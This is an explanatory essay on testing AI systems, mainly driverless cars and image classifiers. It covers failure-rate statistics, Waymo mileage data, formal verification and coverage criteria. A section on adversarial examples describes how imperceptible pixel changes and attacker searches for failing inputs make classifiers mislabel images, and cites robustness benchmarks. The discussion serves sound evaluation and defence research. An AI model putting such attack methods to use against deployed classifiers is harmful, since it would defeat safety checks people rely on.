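# Validating AI systems by structured testing and simulation instead of random testing

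## Why AI systems are tested, and why random testing is not enough

Testing an AI system means running it on chosen inputs and checking whether its responses meet a stated requirement. Engineers test machines of every kind, but they can also check most of them by analysing their designs. For example, they can calculate the stresses in a bridge or use a proof tool to check the code of a short control program. Such analysis seldom works for neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written instructions, so most of the evidence that a driverless car or a language model is safe comes from trials. Because trials on public roads or with real users are slow and sometimes dangerous, developers run many of them in simulators.

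The simplest way to choose trials is at random. Structured testing instead chooses them by how much behaviour they exercise, how difficult they are, how often their situations occur in practice, or how likely they are to expose a fault. The case for structured testing starts from arithmetic about rare failures, which reliability engineers had worked out for aircraft software by the early 1990s.

### The parts of a test

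*Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis, 2023) describes a setup in which a generator applies test cases to the system under test, which is either the AI system or the machine that contains it. Each test case is an input or a sequence of inputs. An oracle, which may be a program or a human expert, judges each response as a pass or a fail. The requirement is a property P(x, y) that is either true or false for an input x and response y, and the system satisfies P if P is true for every possible test case.

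*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to driving. A test case sets the starting state of the car under test and the whole sequence of positions and speeds of the other road users. The response is the car's motion. The test case and response together form a scenario, which is a series of snapshots of the traffic. The oracle checks these snapshots against conditions such as avoiding a collision or obeying a traffic rule.

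A verdict also needs a stated range of conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. It covers the road types, speeds, weather, hours of the day and traffic rules under which the system is meant to work. Li and colleagues assume working brakes, law-abiding traffic and roads free of temporary construction sites, and they leave everything else to separate techniques. Good results under these assumptions would not show whether a car can handle construction sites. In May 2026 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handle such sites, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026).

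In black-box testing, testers see only the system's inputs and outputs. In white-box testing, they also have a model of its internals and use it to choose test cases, for instance to reach a branch of the program that no earlier test has reached. Sifakis holds that only black-box testing currently applies to neural networks. A developer can read every number inside a network, but a list of several million numbers is not yet a model that anyone can reason with.

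### Proof and refutation

A single failing test case shows that a system does not satisfy P, but passing test cases show that it does only if they cover every input. Sifakis points out that testing every input is feasible only for systems with no memory and a finite set of inputs, such as simple logic circuits. Even a single colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible values. Formal verification instead analyses a mathematical model of the system, which can yield a conclusion about all inputs at once.

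Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for model checking, one of the main techniques of formal verification, thinks engineers can validate neural networks only by testing. He grants that a proof is possible in principle. In a feed-forward network, where signals pass in one direction, one can follow the values layer by layer, and he cites Reluplex, a 2017 solver that works on such networks. The obstacle is the nonlinear function applied at each unit. In the most common design, a unit is either off or passes its input along, so a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations of on and off to consider. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2023) extend the conclusion to entire autonomous systems, which they think can realistically be validated as a whole only by simulation and testing.

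A group at the University of California, Berkeley, has been pursuing the opposite approach since 2016. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) want AI systems that are provably correct against mathematical requirements. Such a proof needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a formal property, and they concede that all three are hard to get. Nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian, for example, so they specify the behaviour of the whole car instead of its neural network, requiring the car to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving.

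The next difficulty is modeling the environment. In rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and a model that lets other drivers do anything will always include scenarios that end in a crash. Seshia and colleagues propose working out which assumptions about the surroundings are enough for the guarantee to hold, and having the car monitor those assumptions as it drives. They had shown this only in simple cases.

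Verification tools in 2025 and 2026 prove useful but limited statements about trained networks. The user supplies the network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The tool computes bounds on the values that can occur in each layer, and where the bounds are too loose, it splits the region and tries again. For a small control network with a few numerical inputs, this can cover the full operating range. For a large image classifier, a proof typically shows only that no pixel changes below a certain size will alter the label of one particular photograph, so each photograph needs its own proof.

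"Only by testing" is too strong for small networks and local properties, but it still describes the situation fairly well for a complete car in traffic. The two camps are also closer than their papers' titles suggest, because Seshia and colleagues count simulation guided by a formal requirement as a kind of formal verification. Even a finished proof would not settle the matter. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that proofs can contain mistakes and, more fundamentally, that a proof concerns a description of the product and its surroundings. Whether that description fits the real product and surroundings still has to be checked empirically.

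### Two meanings of random testing

Random testing can mean drawing test cases evenly from all possible inputs, or drawing them as often as they occur in use. Reliability engineers want the second, because a system's failure rate depends on its operating distribution, which is how often each situation arises in use. Littlewood and Strigini remark that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

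Suppose a car never fails in clear weather but fails on one foggy trip in 1,000, and one trip in 100 is foggy. Its true failure rate is one trip in 100,000. A tester who samples equal numbers of clear and foggy trips will see about one failure in 2,000 trips. This finds the fault fifty times sooner than sampling trips as they naturally occur, but it also overstates the failure rate by a factor of fifty. If the fault occurred in clear weather instead, equal sampling would understate the rate. To estimate the true rate, the tester must know how often each kind of weather occurs and reweight the results accordingly.

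Spreading test cases evenly also requires the tester to choose which quantity to spread them over. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so cases spread evenly over speed are not spread evenly over braking distance. If images are drawn evenly over all possible pixel values, nearly all of them are noise.

### What a run without failures supports

Let a tester draw n independent test cases from the operating distribution, and let the system fail on each with the same unknown probability p. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a large p. To get a bound at 95% confidence, find the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

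(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the system fails at most about once in 1,000 trials. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true failure probability were higher than the bound, 3,000 trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The result also assumes that the oracle detects every failure and that the system doesn't change during testing.

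When testing is measured in hours instead of trials, the bound on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. Sifakis gives 10⁻⁸ failures per hour as an example of a satisfactory level for critical systems. Supporting that figure takes 3 × 10⁸ hours of testing without a failure, or about 34,000 years if only one copy of the system is running.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

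They then examined the usual ways around this problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the line to predict later rates. They tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs, assuming for the sake of argument that the line stays straight. One program would reach the required failure rate only after 23 bugs had been removed, and the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

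Redundancy does not remove the need to test for very rare failures, because redundant programs may not fail independently. If three separately written programs vote, and each fails independently once in a million runs, two of them fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts, because some inputs are hard for everybody. To confirm that the programs are independent enough, a tester would have to look for joint failures that are almost never seen. A car that checks a camera network against a lidar network relies on a similar assumption of independence.

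Their analysis has one real loophole, which is that the testing requirement is a number of trials, and a trial can take less time than real operation. By their figures, at a tenth of a second per input, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while one that receives one input a day needs about 16 months. They set this aside because flight controls belong to the first kind. Still, it is much of the reason fast simulators are attractive, provided that a simulated trial can stand in for a real one.

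Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which the tester starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. If the tester starts with no opinion, the chance that a system survives a further time t after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand. A favorable prior belief can raise that chance, but the increase then comes from the belief rather than the testing. To conclude after a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, the tester must have more or less believed it from the start.

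Such extreme reliability can matter when many aircraft fly for many years. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that 10⁻⁹ failures per hour still leaves roughly a one in ten chance of a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems. Their more practical suggestion is to design the surrounding system so that less depends on the software. British nuclear guidance at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. By the bound above, a tester could support that figure with about 30,000 trials without a failure.

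According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding level, but elsewhere acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with such techniques.

### The mileage of driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. The death rate for American drivers was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. Showing the same for injuries or ordinary crashes takes far fewer miles, because those events are more common.

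| Miles a fleet must drive to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rate no higher than the human one, with no event at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| a rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

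The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The number of miles needed is n = λ₁ · ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁))², where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's. Because the difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, a small improvement takes a very large number of miles to establish. Over 11 billion miles, the test must distinguish about 99 deaths from about 124. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need some 500 years to cover that distance.

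In ten years the fleets have grown well beyond a hundred cars. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five American cities by the end of June 2026, and were adding about 50 million each quarter. At that pace, Waymo would have passed 275 million miles in early July, but reaching 11 billion would take about another 55 years.

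The first figure assumes a record without deaths. Tucson.com reports that federal data for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car struck the rider and drove off. Whether this counts as a failure of the Waymo car depends on the oracle, and many people would say it does not. If it counts, the 95% bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim.

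The evidence on injuries is much better. El Español reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that comes to about 180 Waymo crashes, enough to estimate Waymo's rate to within roughly 15% if the crashes are independent and the rate is steady. These figures come from Waymo, but a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* (2026).

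That study also shows how much the results depend on what is counted. Its researchers started from 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles and judged that only 22% would have reached the police had a human been driving. They could calculate a meaningful crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had volunteered its mileage. The results also depend on which human drivers are used for comparison. In Phoenix the human benchmark is 1.98 injury crashes per million miles, about half the figure for the five cities together. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that average human traffic includes old cars without automatic emergency braking. These issues don't eliminate the advantage, but they affect how much of it is due to the driving software.

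A different criticism is that Kalra and Paddock asked for too much by assuming that nothing was known about the car beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on the System Safety mailing list, argues that nobody develops a vehicle without many precautions, and that the sensible question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. The criticism is fair, but it does not make test mileage sufficient evidence of safety. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

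Each of these totals combines miles driven by different versions of the software. Sifakis and Harel note that makers of autonomous vehicles can change critical software by over-the-air update, contrary to standard engineering practice, and the repair for freeway construction sites was presumably one of many changes. The zero-failure bound assumes that p is constant, but each new version has its own p, and miles driven by earlier versions are evidence about it only to the extent that the new version behaves like them.

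Updates usually improve software, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that the possible harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by that fix. They also show that later fixes tend to improve reliability less. In one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

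If a company replaced its driving software every quarter and counted only the current version's miles, 50 million miles without a death would show only that the fatality rate is at most 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's report. To claim a lower rate, the company has to use evidence from earlier versions, which requires some reason to think the new version still handles the situations the old one handled. Driving more random miles is a slow way to check this, since most of them contain nothing difficult. A chosen set of test cases could check it faster, if the tester can say which situations the set covers and how much evidence a pass provides.

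## What a rigorous test method must satisfy

In *Testing System Intelligence*, Sifakis defines one function for what a set of test cases covers and another for how strongly the results support the property being tested. He also lists conditions that the two functions must meet.

### Coverage, score and equivalence

The efficiency function, eff(T), takes a set of test cases T and returns a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far T explores the behaviour relevant to the property P, regardless of whether the system passes. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, call this function coverage, the more common name. For ordinary software, it might be the fraction of lines of code that the test cases execute.

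The score function sc(T, R) takes the test cases T and the system's responses R and returns a measure of how likely it is that the system satisfies P. Sifakis deliberately leaves its exact form open. The simplest score is the pass rate, and a statistical method would add a confidence level and a range.

He also needs to define when two test cases amount to the same test. He calls t₁ and t₂ equivalent with respect to P, written t₁ ≈ t₂, if P(t₁, r₁) = P(t₂, r₂) for any corresponding responses r₁ and r₂. Testers who trust the equivalence can run just one case from each class. If they doubt it, they can run two cases from the same class and check whether the verdicts differ, a technique called metamorphic testing. Li and colleagues (2025) report that an autopilot can pass a driving test and then fail it when the tester rotates the whole scene on the map, with every distance and speed unchanged.

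The definition makes sense if equivalence comes from the requirement instead of from the system's behaviour. Two cases are then equivalent if the oracle gives no reason to expect a pass on one and a fail on the other. Sifakis's later argument about adversarial examples depends on this reading. Read literally, the definition doesn't work, because any two cases that the system passes would be equivalent, and for a faultless system one test would be as good as any other. A pass and a fail could also never be equivalent, so metamorphic testing could never find anything.

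### The requirements, tried on a small example

Sifakis names three minimal requirements and adds two that he leaves unnamed. These two, called composition and accuracy here, are meant to let testers build test sets step by step.

| Requirement | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | T₁ ⊆ T₂ implies eff(T₁) ≤ eff(T₂) | Adding test cases never lowers coverage |
| Consistency | t₁ ≈ t₂ implies eff({t₁}) = eff({t₂}) | Equivalent test cases count equally |
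| Reproducibility | eff(T₁) = eff(T₂) implies sc(T₁, R₁) ~ sc(T₂, R₂) | Equal coverage gives similar scores |
| Composition | eff(T₁) = eff(T₂) and eff(T₃) = eff(T₄) implies eff(T₁ ∪ T₃) = eff(T₂ ∪ T₄) | The coverage of a combined set depends only on the coverage of its parts |
| Accuracy | (no formula) | As coverage rises, the score becomes more accurate |

The sign ~ means "similar within some margin", and Li and colleagues add that the theory behind the test method should estimate that margin.

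For example, a tester might check that a warehouse robot stops before it touches an obstacle. The tester sorts test cases by light (bright or dark) and floor (dry or wet), which gives four combinations. Coverage is the fraction of these combinations that contain at least one test case, and the score is the pass rate. The tester assumes that the obstacle's colour makes no difference, and so treats cases that differ only in colour as equivalent.

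This method satisfies monotonicity, because adding a test case can't make a covered combination uncovered. Measuring coverage as the share of tests run in the dark would violate monotonicity, since each test in the light would lower the figure. The method also satisfies consistency, because any single test case covers exactly one combination. A measure that gave extra credit for red obstacles would violate consistency.

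Measuring coverage doesn't make a test reproducible, because testers with the same coverage can get different scores for the same system. Suppose a robot always stops in time except on wet floors in the dark, where it never does. A tester who leaves out the dark, wet combination covers 75% of the combinations of lighting and floor condition and gets a score of 100%. Another who leaves out the bright, dry combination has the same coverage but gets 67%. Scores can differ even at full coverage. A tester who runs 97 cases on bright, dry floors and one in each other combination reports 99%, while one who runs 25 in each reports 75%.

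Testers can easily fix part of this problem by calculating a pass rate for each combination, averaging the four rates, and comparing only test sets that cover the same combinations. Every complete set then scores 75%. But if the robot misses only black obstacles on dark, wet floors, a tester who uses a white box on such a floor will report 100%, while one who uses a black box will report 75%. Reproducibility therefore depends partly on the assumption that the tester's categories capture the differences that affect the system's behaviour, and for a neural network nobody knows in advance which differences those are.

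Random sampling within each combination limits how much testers' scores differ. If half the obstacles are black and each tester draws 100 cases per combination, both will get scores near 87.5%, and their scores will be within about 3.5 percentage points of each other 95% of the time. Plain random testing at real-world frequencies gives a similar guarantee, but it is slow to find rare failures.

One problem with the composition requirement is that it rules out percentage coverage altogether. Suppose T₁ covers the two bright combinations and T₂ the two dark ones, so each has 50% coverage. Adding T₁ to both leaves the first set at 50% but raises the second to 100%, which violates the requirement that they remain equal. The same argument rules out percentages of code lines or branches, which Sifakis himself gives as examples of efficiency functions. One solution is to record which combinations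 a set covers instead of how many. Another is to measure a set by its hardest test case, if testers can rank difficulty on a single scale. Combining two sets whose hardest cases are equally hard then leaves the measure unchanged.

### A theorem from 1975

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart proved that testing can show a program to be free of errors if the rule for choosing test sets is reliable and valid. A rule is reliable if a program that passes one test set allowed by the rule passes all of them. It is valid if, for every error in a program, the rule allows some test set that can reveal it. Zhu, Hall and May describe both properties in their survey of the field, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997).

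To prove this, suppose a program passes one test set allowed by a valid and reliable rule but still contains an error. Because the rule is valid, it also allows a test set that reveals the error, but the program must pass that set too because the rule is reliable, which is a contradiction. However, Howden showed in 1976 that no computable rule is both valid and reliable.

Sifakis's reproducibility is a weaker version of reliability that uses a score instead of a simple pass and requires similar results rather than the same ones. He has no direct counterpart to validity. This matters because a tester who measures coverage only over bright aisles will give the robot a score of 100% every time, which is perfectly reproducible but doesn't show how the robot performs in the dark. Sifakis's accuracy requirement should exclude this method, but he gives it a single sentence and does not explain how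 to check accuracy without already knowing how the system behaves.

After Howden's result, researchers looked for workable approximations and wrote axioms for them. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, checked five existing rules against her axioms and found that only two satisfied them all. Monotonicity was central to her list. In 1993 Zhu and Hall added a law of diminishing returns, which says that the same batch of tests adds less when more testing has come before it. Percentage coverage follows this law. In the robot example, the two dark combinations add 50 percentage points to an empty test set but only 25 to a set that already contains one of them. On this point the older axioms fit testing practice better than Sifakis's composition requirement.

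### Six systems compared

To show how far rigorous testing reaches, Sifakis compares six systems and grades the evidence that testing can supply for each.

| System | Property | Oracle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | Newton's theory | Measurements | Conclusive |
| Flight controller | Safety properties | Automated analysis of its runs | Conclusive |
| Human population | Response to a treatment such as a vaccine | Experts analysing clinical data | Statistical |
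| Image classifier | Correct labelling of cats and dogs | A person with clear criteria | Statistical, with a question mark |
| Simulated self-driving system | Formally stated rules, such as traffic rules | Automated analysis of its runs | Statistical, with a question mark |
| ChatGPT | Suitable answers to questions | A person with subjective criteria | No objective evidence |

Testers have mathematical models of the solar system and the flight controller, which they can use to pick test cases and to reason about cases they never run. Even so, "conclusive" is too strong a word for the results of these tests. Newton's theory had passed tests for more than 170 years when Le Verrier showed in 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than the theory predicts. Sifakis writes in the same paper that failing to falsify a safety property indicates only a certain degree of validity.

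The vaccine trial is the most useful precedent for AI, because nobody has a detailed model of how each person's body will respond. Statisticians instead divide the population into classes and sample each class according to its significance, which they can do because they know roughly who is in the population. The image classifier and the driving system lack a comparable account of which images or traffic situations exist and how much each kind should count. The oracle is a lesser difficulty for these two systems, since a person can recognise a cat and a program can check a traffic rule. For ChatGPT, Sifakis finds neither a precise property to test nor a way to sample natural language.

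His framework also limits which properties a tester can check. P must relate observable inputs to observable outputs, so he rules out claims about a system's beliefs or intentions. He adds that fairness is difficult, if not impossible, to specify and test. That seems hasty, because a tester can compare a lending model's error rates for two groups of applicants. But this comparison falls outside his framework, because it involves many responses together and P(x, y) applies to only one response at a time.

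### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network misclassifies it. Let t₁ be a photograph of a cat that the network labels correctly, and t₂ an altered copy that it labels as a dog. The human oracle can't tell them apart, so t₁ ≈ t₂. Consistency then implies that they have equal coverage, and reproducibility implies that they should have similar scores, but the network passes t₁ and fails t₂.

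Sifakis does not say which requirement fails, so the tester can choose to keep either consistency or reproducibility. A tester who keeps consistency must accept that test sets with equal coverage can give very different scores. To keep reproducibility instead, the tester must give t₁ and t₂ different coverage, which violates consistency and requires a distinction that no human judge can see.

A single pair of photographs is weak evidence of a problem, since any imperfect classifier will pass some tests and fail others. The conflict is serious because it persists in large test sets. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 models that their developers had trained to resist such attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the most robust model labels 93.6% of the test photographs correctly. When an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps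 out of 255, the figure falls to 75.28%, although the pictures look the same to a person. This 18-point gap is much larger than the sampling error for 10,000 photographs, which is less than one point. Over all 98 models in that category, average accuracy falls from 87.5% to 53.4%.

Sifakis suggests that testers could relax the violated requirement if they had statistical criteria describing the root causes of adversarial examples and the factors that amplify them. Researchers had already supplied part of this. Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate the proportion of inputs that violate a property, where earlier verification methods asked only whether any such input exists. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still builds on their definition. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, write the corresponding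 measure of robustness for an image x with correct label y as

PR(x, γ) = Pr[f(x + δ) = y],

where f is the classifier and δ is a random change no larger than γ. A test case in this scheme is a photograph together with a distribution of small changes to it, and its score is the estimated share of altered copies that the network labels correctly. If adversarial copies are rare, they lower every tester's score by about the same small amount, and reproducibility holds to within sampling error.

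The repair works only for random changes, because an attacker searches for the copies that fail, however rare they are. Zhang and colleagues compared 229 models and found that training against worst-case attacks usually improves resistance to random changes as well, but that training aimed at random changes gives up some resistance to attack. A good score under random noise is therefore poor evidence of security. The measure also counts failures without identifying their root causes, which Sifakis asked for.

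*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises a different objection, that no finite sample can verify that the share of failing copies is below a given limit. A tester can only claim that it is with some level of confidence. This is true of every statistical test, including the mileage bounds for driverless cars, so it is no special reason to reject this one.

### Why whole systems leave only testing

In 2022, Sifakis and Harel argued for relying on simulation and testing to validate whole autonomous systems, only partly because of neural networks. A traffic system contains a changing number of vehicles that move about and coordinate differently depending on where they are. When the number of components can vary, verification runs into undecidability, which means that no algorithm can determine for every such system whether it is correct, even if each component is simple. Proving each vehicle safe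 is also not enough, because four cars that arrive together at a four-way stop and strictly obey the right-of-way rule can wait for each other forever.

They conclude that formal verification of a whole system's properties is not feasible. This does not follow from undecidability, which rules out a general algorithm but not a proof for a particular system. Li and colleagues rely on such a proof. By their account, if each car drives safely within the space that the traffic rules give it, the traffic as a whole is safe. This reduces the problem to one car at a time, but testing remains necessary because the car contains neural networks, not because of undecidability.

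Sifakis and Harel propose a test environment with a simulator, a generator that steers it towards chosen situations, and a monitor that acts as the oracle. The generator needs a coverage criterion to work towards, but they say it is unclear how to define one. A programmer can measure how much of a program a test has executed because the code lists every line, but there is no complete list of the requirements on a self-driving car or of the scenarios it may meet. For the same reason, they do not accept a low accident rate per simulated mile as a near guarantee of safety. Some simulated miles are more informative than others, and someone has to show how simulated miles relate to real miles.

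They do suggest ways to shrink the problem, such as grouping traffic situations in which the same vehicles constrain one another. Two cases of three cars following each other in a lane would count as one situation if the speeds and positions in one were close enough to those in the other. How close they must be depends on the car's software, just as whether the obstacle's colour mattered depended on the robot.

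### The missing coverage function

Sifakis's requirements are good for rejecting bad methods. In the robot example, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to find a flaw in a coverage measure that looks reasonable. But the requirements don't explain how to construct a good measure, and Sifakis offers none for neural networks. Code coverage doesn't work for them because a typical image classifier executes the same code for every picture, so one photograph would give full coverage. In their 2024 restatement of the framework, Li and colleagues keep only reproducibility from the list of requirements and acknowledge that adequate coverage criteria for driving are hard to define.

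Ordinary software falls short of this standard too. It has many coverage measures, but Zhu and colleagues wrote in 1997 that it was still unclear exactly how any of them relates to the reliability of software that passes the test. Sifakis is asking AI testers for something that software testers had not achieved after two decades of work, so the distinction he draws between the flight controller and AI systems is less sharp than it looks. The flight controller differs more in having a mathematical model than in having a better theory of testing.

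By 2025 Li and colleagues were arguing that coverage presupposes consistent system behaviour, and that the necessary safety guarantees seem impossible unless developers design autopilots to be testable. For existing systems, testers can at least check reproducibility by experiment. Two teams can independently build test sets with equal coverage by some proposed measure, run them on the same system, and compare the scores. If the scores differ by more than sampling error, the measure omits something that affects the system's behaviour.

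## Measuring how much has been tested

### Lines, branches and paths

Programmers usually measure coverage on a program's source code. Line coverage is the share of lines that at least one test executes. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce, so an "if" statement is fully covered only when the tests make its condition both true and false. Path coverage is the share of routes through the program, from start to finish, that the tests follow.

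Suppose a braking program sets a grip value to zero on ice, and a few lines later divides by that value if the road slopes. One test on flat ice and another on a dry slope together execute every line and both outcomes of each decision, but they cover only two of the four paths. The program crashes on an untested path, the icy slope. Twenty such decisions in a row give more than a million paths, and a loop can make the number unlimited, so programmers rarely aim for full path coverage.

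Aviation regulators expect a compromise called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, the rule "brake if there is an obstacle and it is either close or approaching fast" has three conditions and therefore eight combinations, but four tests are enough.

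| Obstacle | Close | Fast | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

Changing only the obstacle (first two rows), only the closeness (first and third rows), or only the speed (last two rows) changes the outcome.

None of these measures is much use for a neural network, which runs the same code for every input. Sifakis (2026) writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that a network's behaviour emerges from millions of parameters instead of explicit rules. *DeepXplore* (2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of fifteen networks, built for tasks such as reading handwritten digits, steering a car and detecting malware. The ten inputs executed every line of each network's Python code. A developer could replace all the learned parameters with random ones and line coverage would still be 100%.

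### Dividing up the operating conditions

Testers can instead measure coverage over the situations the system will meet. In the classification tree method, they list the aspects of a situation that might matter, such as weather and lighting, and divide each aspect into classes that don't overlap and together cover every possibility. A test case combines one class from each aspect. The warehouse robot's four combinations of light and floor are the test cases of a very small classification tree.

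Testers of cars and trains often use an ontology because a tree records relations between things poorly. An ontology formally describes the kinds of things in the operational design domain, their attributes and their relations. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, builds one for driverless trains that must detect obstacles. It covers the track, the signals, the roads that cross the line, the weather and other actors. Logical rules in an ontology can exclude impossible combinations, such as falling snow inside a tunnel.

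Tests that fully cover an ontology can still miss whatever its makers left out. *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) makes a similar point about collections of recorded scenarios. Testers generate test cases from the scenarios in the collection that also lie inside the operational design domain, so any part of the domain missing from the collection gets no tests. This gap doesn't lower the coverage figure, because the denominator excludes the missing part.

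Traffic also varies continuously, so any division into classes has to stop at some level of detail. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) uses a common scheme with three levels. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in from the left". A logical scenario gives ranges, for example a speed between 60 and 130 km/h and a gap between 5 and 50 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every value, which is necessary to run it in a simulator. One logical scenario can produce infinitely many concrete ones, so a tester who reports covering every logical scenario may have tried each at only one speed and one gap.

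Li and colleagues separate the static part of a driving scenario from the dynamic part and treat coverage of each as an independent problem. The static part is the road layout, including signs and signals, and the pattern of traffic on it. The dynamic part is where the other road users start and how they move.

Choosing routes at random covers the static part badly. Carla, a widely used open-source driving simulator, has only two roundabouts in its ten built-in maps, according to Li and colleagues. Random routes will seldom include either, and even a tester who reaches them many times has tested only two roundabouts.

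Li and colleagues describe two systematic alternatives. Testers can start from data, either by sorting the junctions on detailed maps by shape or by extracting from accident reports what the vehicles were doing just before they crashed. They can also start from a model that assumes every road network is made up of a few basic patterns. The model can produce layouts that nobody has recorded, which the data can't, but its coverage figure depends on the assumption that a system that drives well through each pattern will also drive well through all of them joined together.

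In *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2023) used the second approach on junctions. They turned a map from the LGSVL simulator into a graph of road segments, and their generator steered vehicles towards risky situations at each type of junction, where particular traffic rules apply. This exposed many flaws in the simulator that they judge would have been very hard to find by random exploration.

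The dynamic part has no comparable list of patterns, because positions and speeds vary continuously and the vehicles react to one another. Most researchers therefore rank test cases by difficulty instead of trying to cover this part evenly.

### Combinations of factors

Once testers have a list of factors and values, they must decide which combinations to run. Suppose a driving test has ten factors, such as weather, lighting, road surface and the type of vehicle ahead, and each has four values. This gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute of simulation each, running them all on one computer would take about two years.

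Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests needed by requiring only that every combination of values for a few factors appears somewhere in the suite. In pairwise testing, every value of each factor must occur at least once with every value of every other factor. Ten factors with four values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720. A single test covers 45 of these combinations, one for each pair of factors. More generally, t-way coverage requires every combination of values for every group of t factors.

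| Factors combined (t) | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests that could suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 720 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The last column is a lower bound. Any two factors have 16 pairs of values and each test contains only one of them, so a pairwise suite needs at least 16 tests. With ten factors it needs more. Sixteen tests contain 16 × 45 = 720 pairs, the same as the number to be covered, so each pair would have to appear exactly once and each value in exactly four tests. Each test would then share a value with three others on each factor, for a total of 30 matches. With only 15 other tests, at least one would match it on two factors and repeat a pair. Common tools produce suites of about 30 tests for a problem of this size.

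Random testing is a fairer baseline for judging pairwise testing than the full set of a million combinations. Thirty tests with every value drawn evenly at random already contain about 86% of the pairs on average, because the chance that a particular pair is missing is (15/16)³⁰, or 14%. It takes about 100 random tests to bring the expected number of missing pairs down to one. Pairwise testing therefore needs about a third as many tests, and it guarantees that every pair is included, whereas with random testing each pair is only very likely to be included.

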